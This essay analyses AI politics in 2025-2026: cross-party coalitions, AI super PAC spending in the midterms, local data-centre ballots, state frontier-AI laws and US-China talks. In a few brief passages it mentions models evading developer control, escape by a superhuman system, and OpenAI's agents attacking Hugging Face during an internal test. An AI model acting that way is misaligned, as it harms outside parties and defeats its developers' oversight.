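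The Future of Life Institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration on 4 March. The text contains 33 principles, although news reports said 34. The endorsers ranged from Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck to the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Ralph Nader. PauseAI, ControlAI and the parents' group Parents RISE! also signed. Early reports said the AFL-CIO had signed, but the signatory was its Tech Institute, a separate body.

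Hardin (2026) announced in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that the Future of Life Institute would also spend up to $8 million on advertisements in five states. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave the institute much of its money in a single 2021 gift of cryptocurrency worth about $665 million.

The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. They also want an off-switch for powerful systems and pre-release tests of whether chatbots make users more suicidal. They want laws that deny AI legal personhood and allow prison sentences for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. However, the signatories agree only with "the spirit" of these principles, so each can ignore the ones they dislike.

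The declaration never mentions data centres, electricity or water, though residents have won some of their clearest victories over AI companies on those subjects. It gives people rights over their personal data but doesn't promise artists any payment. It says AI's benefits should be shared broadly, without mentioning taxes or unions. It also doesn't mention China, and offers no way to stop a foreign company from building what an American one may not. Adding any of these would probably have meant fewer signatures.

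### What the partners have done since

On 15 September 2026 the institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, which nearly 300 people attended. The speakers included Senator Bernie Sanders and Bannon, and the programme also listed Coxon, Garcia, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, and wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who spoke next, wanted to cut China off from American chips and send Chinese nationals home from American laboratories.

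Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, observes that most speakers wanted stronger safeguards but disagreed on which ones. The disagreement over China matters a great deal because Sanders needs the Chinese government to be willing to accept limits, and it has less reason to be willing if the United States is trying to cut off its industry's supply of chips. Bannon's supporters could reply that only pressure will get China to negotiate.

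The next day, 20 organisations wrote to the leaders of the Senate to request binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for the states to pass stricter laws (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, but no union or church. Two days after the midterm elections, more than 50 groups made a sensible request, but only to the Democratic leaders in Congress, to keep allies of the technology companies from chairing important committees (Bolden, *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*).

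The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute helped to start, has brought together more than 50 organisations. Many of them are research centres and policy institutes, such as the Atlantic Council. These groups can write a good bill, but they have no large membership that could strike or vote together.

By December 2026, the best-documented joint acts of left and right were a declaration, an assembly and a letter. The two sides may have done more in private or in state capitals. One attempt to build a lasting cross-party organisation had already failed. In March, dozens of New Yorkers met in a church hall under the name Humans First. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that they included Joe Allen, an associate of Bannon's, and Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. NBC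 News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that half an hour into the meeting, the White House adviser David Sacks called the group "a censorship power play". A month later, Humans First relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" led by Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump.

This may not have been a loss. Spitfire News reports that Kremer took a group to the office of Florida's Republican House speaker to demand a vote on a bill requiring a parent's permission for children to open accounts with chatbot companions. The speaker had said he would not hold one. Trump supporters were more likely to change his mind than a mixed group, which supports Leicht's case for narrow organisations.

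### Disagreements within the alliance

In October 2026 a couple of dozen people held a picnic in a San Francisco park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) records their argument about what to ask for. Skye Gunasekaran, an AI researcher at a software company, thought safety was an engineering problem and that better cybersecurity would help a lot. Matthew Khoriaty wanted heavy regulation, with companies liable for harm in the same way as people who keep dangerous animals. Elliot Callender, who had spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI, wanted a complete stop, because a superhuman system would need to escape only once.

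People who want regulation and people who want a halt can work together for some time, since both need a government that can stop a training run. They will disagree when a government offers to license such runs. Khoriaty might welcome the offer, but Callender would see a license as permission to risk catastrophe.

The London march exposed another disagreement, between people who worry about present harms and people who fear extinction. Frieda Lurken, who co-founded Pull the Plug, said that campaigners don't have to choose between the two. But Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, attended and felt afterwards that he had supported "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". One speaker had hardly mentioned AI. In the United States, the two camps have backed rival candidates. In a North Carolina primary, a super PAC led by an AI safety advocate supported Representative Valerie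 Foushee, who narrowly beat a challenger Sanders had endorsed.

Some critics on the left object to the word "safety". *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. In the 1940s the Truman administration promised to protect Black Americans from "lawless" violence. Murakawa argues that this made violence by the police look lawful by contrast, so reformers improved police procedures instead of challenging what the police did. Chen fears that campaigners for "safe AI" will likewise end up checking audits and risk reports while companies go on collecting people's data and weakening their workers.

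The alliance's own documents give Chen some support. The declaration opposes AI monopolies and calls for shared prosperity, but the September letter to the Senate, which its signatories called a minimum, leaves both out and concentrates on standards and audits. But legislators can require audits by law far more easily than they can redistribute economic power, and an auditor who can block a release has real power over a company.

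### Donors and lost benefits

Dawn reports that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss the Future of Life Institute's work as doomerism that would slow innovation and help China. House Speaker Mike Johnson used the same argument about China in September to reject a moratorium. The industry's allies also say that rich donors manufacture the opposition, and there is evidence that such donors at least fund some of it. The Washington Examiner traces Humans First to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and have funded much AI safety research. An anonymous person who works in the AI industry funds Pull the Plug. Pollard reports that Humanity AI, an alliance of foundations, has committed $500 million to giving people more say over AI. Cheddar names the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network as its leaders, and Omidyar also sits on the Pro-Human AI Coalition's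 steering committee.

Because of the free-rider problem, a cause this widely shared was always likely to need donors. The industry's side also pays for support. A marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers $5,000 for each TikTok video warning about Chinese AI. How much a group depends on its donors is more useful to know than where its money comes from, which doesn't settle whether its supporters are sincere. Without donors, the residents of Howell would probably still have turned out to defend their own township, but Pull the Plug might not survive.

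The objection about lost benefits is more serious, because it would hold even if everyone paid for a subscription. The declaration promises "unprecedented health and prosperity" from AI tools that people can control, so its signatories assume that these are possible without superintelligence. At the New Orleans conference, participants pointed to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Patients would lose little from a ban on superintelligence if most medical advances come from specialised programs like that, but if those advances depend on much more capable general systems, a long ban would mean that some people die of diseases that doctors could otherwise have cured.

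How much people would lose from a ban depends partly on how it could end. The declaration would allow superintelligence once there was scientific consensus and public support, but it doesn't specify who would decide when those conditions were met. Sanders proposed a permanent ban.

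## What elections and laws in 2025 and 2026 show

The US congressional elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which two large political funds fought over AI regulation. Both got most of their money from the technology industry. Public First wanted stricter rules, while Leading the Future wanted light federal rules that would override state laws.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
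| Well-known backers | Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI |
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time of the count |
| Spending on the Bores primary | About $15 million for him | More than $8.1 million against him |

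One of the undecided races was for the Senate in Mississippi. Leading the Future had backed the Republican senator, Cindy Hyde-Smith, who lost several days later, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026). The fund's final record is therefore 41 or 42 out of 48.

That score looks much better than Public First's, but a fund's score depends on which candidates it chooses. A fund that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning can expect 38 of them to win even if its advertisements persuade nobody. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which earns goodwill and improves a fund's apparent record. Days before the election, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of the AI funds' direct spending had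 gone to contested general election races.

Candidates don't always agree with the donors who support them. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the fund's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

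Public First could claim wins by two legislators who had written major state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Rutinel's win affected the party balance in Congress more because he unseated a Republican. Public First had spent $600,000 opposing that incumbent.

### The Bores primary and the South Carolina Senate race

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote his state's law on frontier AI, ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future tried to defeat him in the Democratic primary in June, and he came second. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. So voters had no chance to reject AI regulation, and the side that wanted more regulation had spent nearly twice as much as the other side.

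The industry may still have achieved its aim if other state legislators now expect a law like Bores's to bring them $8 million of hostile advertising. But the contest also mobilised people who worry about AI, and in October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the fund had named, said he would give no more.

In the general election, Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina Senate race than on any other competitive race, supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Estimates of its spending range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, becoming the first Democrat in more than two decades to win a Senate seat there. The nickname shows a risk of spending openly. An industry that does so can become a visible opponent for people who had no particular one in mind, and candidates can run against it.

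### Why nobody can tell how many votes AI moved

Andrews might well have won without the nickname. Democrats won 56 per cent of the House vote to Republicans' 42, the widest margin for either party in 50 years, according to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026). They won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) attributes the result to anger over high prices and the war with Iran, and to concern about corruption. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

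Scott Colom, the Democrat who beat Hyde-Smith in Mississippi, campaigned on the cost of living and health care. Trump had won the state by 20 points two years earlier. If a Democrat could win there on those issues, we can't credit AI with the result in South Carolina.

The defeats of Republicans whom Public First supported are further evidence that voters were not choosing mainly on AI. If they had been, Republicans who favoured regulation should have escaped some of the swing, but in the closest races most Republicans lost whichever AI fund had backed them. Public First spent $960,000 supporting Rhett Marques in an Alabama primary, and he went on to lose a district that had just been redrawn to favour his party. To measure AI's effect properly, researchers would have to compare districts where the Democrat campaigned on AI with similar districts where the Democrat did not.

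### What voters decided about data centres

Voters had a more direct say in places that held ballots on data centres. NDTV Profit reported that 43 cities voted for restrictions. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts measures instead of cities, and reports that 40 of the 41 on 3 November went against data centres. Since four of those measures were in one Ohio city, NDTV Profit's figure probably covers the whole year. By mid-November, 46 of the year's 47 measures had gone against data centres, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026).

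Then, on 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Two measures covered the bonds, bringing the total to 46 out of 49. Construction had already begun, and the ballot concerned only how to finance it. Two more towns, in Maine and North Dakota, were due to vote later that month.

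These votes are better evidence of power than the congressional results, because the ballot questions carried no party labels and many of the outcomes were legally binding. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens started more than half of the measures. Technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to an activist group's estimate cited in the same article, but the money achieved little against voters who could refuse permission.

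But the 40 results in November varied widely in strength. Seventeen were full or partial bans, three were six-month pauses in Maine, and nine were advisory. State law also often protects projects that already have approval. In Adams County, Ohio, residents of Sprigg Township spent most of 2026 trying to stop an Amazon data centre and won zoning powers at the ballot. At the next meeting, the township's trustees declined to impose a moratorium and left by the back door while people shouted at them. WCPO's *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting* reports that Amazon's lawyers had already given notice that the company meant to continue.

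The bans seem to have had little effect on the industry as a whole so far. More than 300 local bans had delayed three developments totalling 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into use by 2027. Data Center Watch's estimate of $98 billion in stalled or cancelled projects suggests a larger effect, but it covers every kind of local opposition, not only bans. The bans may even help some companies. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* advises investors that existing data centres will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

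Voters' reasons were mostly local too. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida, said that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also cites electricity costs and local control. Many measures applied only above 25 megawatts, a limit that fits concerns about the grid but has no bearing on what a model can do. WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) reports that shortly after the election, an industry group answered such complaints with a "Good Actor Pledge" to pay for its members' power and use less water.

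### When a company speaks for the public

People who wanted stricter AI rules had a well-funded ally in 2026, largely because of Anthropic and its leaders. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked with Public First, on condition that none of the money went to elections, according to Sledge. That condition keeps the company's own money out of campaigns, but the gift could free other donors' money for them.

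A company with a large stake paid when millions of worried people did not, as Mancur Olson's theory of collective action would predict. There is a good case for accepting the company's help. Without it, candidates like Wiener would have had to face Leading the Future with only small donations. A frontier developer can also tell legislators that a rule is workable, which makes it harder for its competitors to claim otherwise. Its support can be useful even if it is self-interested. DuPont expected to profit from a worldwide limit on CFCs, and the limit still protected the ozone layer.

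The first objection to relying on Anthropic's money is that the company chooses which demands to support. A rule that Anthropic already follows costs it little and may cost a competitor more. People who want a halt to frontier development, or much heavier liability for every developer, have less reason to expect its support. NDTV Profit describes both funds as "unabashed promoters of AI". A company can also stop giving when its interests change, and the people who relied on it would have no organisation of their own to fall back on. Marx's warning that the French peasants' representative was also their master applies here.

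Campaigners can reasonably accept Anthropic's help with demands they share with the company, such as published safety plans and outside testing, as long as they have other support for the demands it would resist. Public First would show its independence most clearly by campaigning for a rule that Anthropic opposed.

### From pressure to law

The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 against blocking state AI laws makes people worried about AI look stronger than they are. The House had already passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, by one vote, as part of a large budget bill. Even Ted Cruz, who had championed the Senate's plan, voted to remove it after it collapsed. Attorneys general, Republican governors, musicians and child-safety groups had all objected to the plan. They could win together because they only had to agree that states should keep their powers, even if they wanted different state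 laws. That December, President Trump tried another way to block state AI laws, ordering the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

State legislators used those powers for different purposes. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy by AI and limited therapists' own use of it. Social workers had pressed for the law. They had a professional body, an obvious interest in the work, and a story about vulnerable patients that legislators could easily understand. The law protects patients from bad advice and does not address catastrophic danger.

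California's frontier AI law, which Governor Newsom signed that September, does address such danger. It covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and explicitly includes a model that evades its developer's control. Wiener introduced the bill, small advocacy groups including Encode sponsored it, and Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill by Wiener a year earlier. The new law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to release a model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount OpenAI took in roughly every 40 minutes in 2025, when its revenue was about $13 billion. The law was in force when OpenAI restarted the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, but it gave no official the power to stop the tests.

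New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a bill by Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The industry lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to change the bill, while more than 150 parents wrote to ask her to sign it as it was. Their letter is an example of people with an everyday worry supporting a rule about much larger dangers. Hochul signed the bill in December after securing changes that removed the ban on release, cut the fines and brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

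Public concern helped in both states because it made inaction awkward for the governors. But a few legislators and professional advocates wrote the text, and the companies had the most influence at the end, when the bills needed only the governor's signature. Both laws explicitly cover catastrophic danger and make it easier to see, but they let the company decide whether to release a model.

### Why stopping a bill is easier than passing one

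The companies have more than one chance to stop a bill in Congress. In the Senate, any 41 senators can block most bills, because ending debate takes 60 votes. The 56 Democrats therefore need at least four Republicans even if they all agree. Leading the Future's spokesman made the same point after the election, saying that AI regulation could not pass "without 60 votes in the Senate".

The president can then veto whatever passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. With 259 seats in the House, the Democrats would need 31 Republicans there and another 11 in the Senate. A committee chair can also decline to schedule a bill. Supporters have to succeed at every one of these points, because opponents can stop a bill at any of them.

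Leading the Future can lose most of its competitive races and still get much of what it wants, because the United States had no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI to begin with. It may need only a few allies on the right committees to block one, whereas Public First has to build a majority in both parties to pass one.

The same rules make it hard for the industry to get a law passed. A federal law overriding California's and New York's acts would ordinarily need 60 Senate votes. Supporters of the ban on state laws put it in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority. After the midterms, they would struggle to get even that. Most likely, the state laws will survive the next two years and Congress will add little to them, so the states will matter more than the size of the Democrats' victory suggests.

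### Asking the public without having to listen

Governments sometimes invite opinions on AI. In December 2024 Britain's government proposed letting companies train AI on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, and received more than 11,500 responses. Of those who answered its online questionnaire, 88 per cent wanted companies to need a licence in every case, and 3 per cent preferred the government's plan. Artists helped to stop the plan. In March 2026 ministers said they no longer had a preferred option, but they did not introduce the licence requirement the artists wanted.

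In early 2025, the White House received over 10,000 comments on its plan for AI, many from people who objected to training AI models on copyrighted work. The plan it published that July did not mention copyright.

Responses to a consultation are poor evidence of what the public thinks, because angry people are the most likely to write in. That gives ministers a fair reason to discount the numbers and an easy excuse for ignoring the arguments. The respondents also had nothing to withhold from ministers, unlike shoppers in an older British dispute over genetically modified crops, who could withhold their money from supermarkets. In 2003 the government held a national debate on the crops, and most participants were hostile, but ministers approved a modified maize the next year. The manufacturer abandoned it within weeks, complaining of the conditions attached. By then, supermarkets had removed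 modified ingredients from their own brands because customers disliked them.

### How far one country's politics reaches

Even a strong American law would not bind a developer in Beijing. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam offered a way to think about this by describing international negotiation as a two-level game. Governments bargain with each other at one level, and at the other each has to get the result accepted at home by legislators, parties and interest groups. Putnam called the set of agreements that would be accepted at home a country's "win-set". Two countries can make a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

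In a hypothetical negotiation, limits on AI are scored from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete halt). The US Senate would accept anything from 0 to 3 and China's leaders anything from 4 to 7, so no agreement is possible. If frightened voters persuade senators to accept limits up to 5, the two sides can settle at 4 or 5. But if the same voters would also punish any senator who settled for less than 8, agreement is impossible again. Pressure at home therefore helps most when it makes people willing to accept a deal they consider too weak, because they think having none is worse.

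At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to raise its oil prices to world levels. Putnam noticed that some officials in each government already wanted those policies, and that foreign demands helped them win the argument at home. Chinese scientists and officials who favour limits on AI might use an American offer in the same way. American voters can make such an offer more likely, even though they can't punish China's leaders.

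The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. Axios reported that after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the U.S. government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese government's statement called the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. An incident channel would be worth having because it could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But it doesn't limit what either country may build, and because it doesn't need Senate approval, a president can also end it alone.

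The European Union has influence over American and Chinese companies because they want European customers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information about the most capable general-purpose models, evaluate them, and restrict or withdraw them from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. For a developer with revenue of $13 billion, the maximum fine would be $390 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The EU postponed many duties on AI in areas such as hiring and credit until December 2027, so its rules on catastrophic danger came into force before many of its rules on everyday harm.

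A company can avoid the Commission's authority by keeping a model out of Europe, if it is willing to lose the sales. The EU has the least power over models that a company uses only in its own offices abroad. Such models can still endanger outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. European voters can influence the terms on which a company sells its models, but stopping a dangerous training run in California is mostly up to Americans.

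Political pressure in the United States and China could now reduce most of the danger, since companies there train nearly all of the most capable models. Similarly, an agreement among three governments ended most nuclear fallout. But each year more organisations can afford to train a model of any given ability, so an agreement between two countries would cover less of the danger over time unless others joined. It would also depend on China, where the government has little to fear from voters and the public mostly likes AI.

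American pressure can still achieve something by itself. An American inspector with the authority to stop OpenAI's tests in July 2026 would not have needed a treaty.
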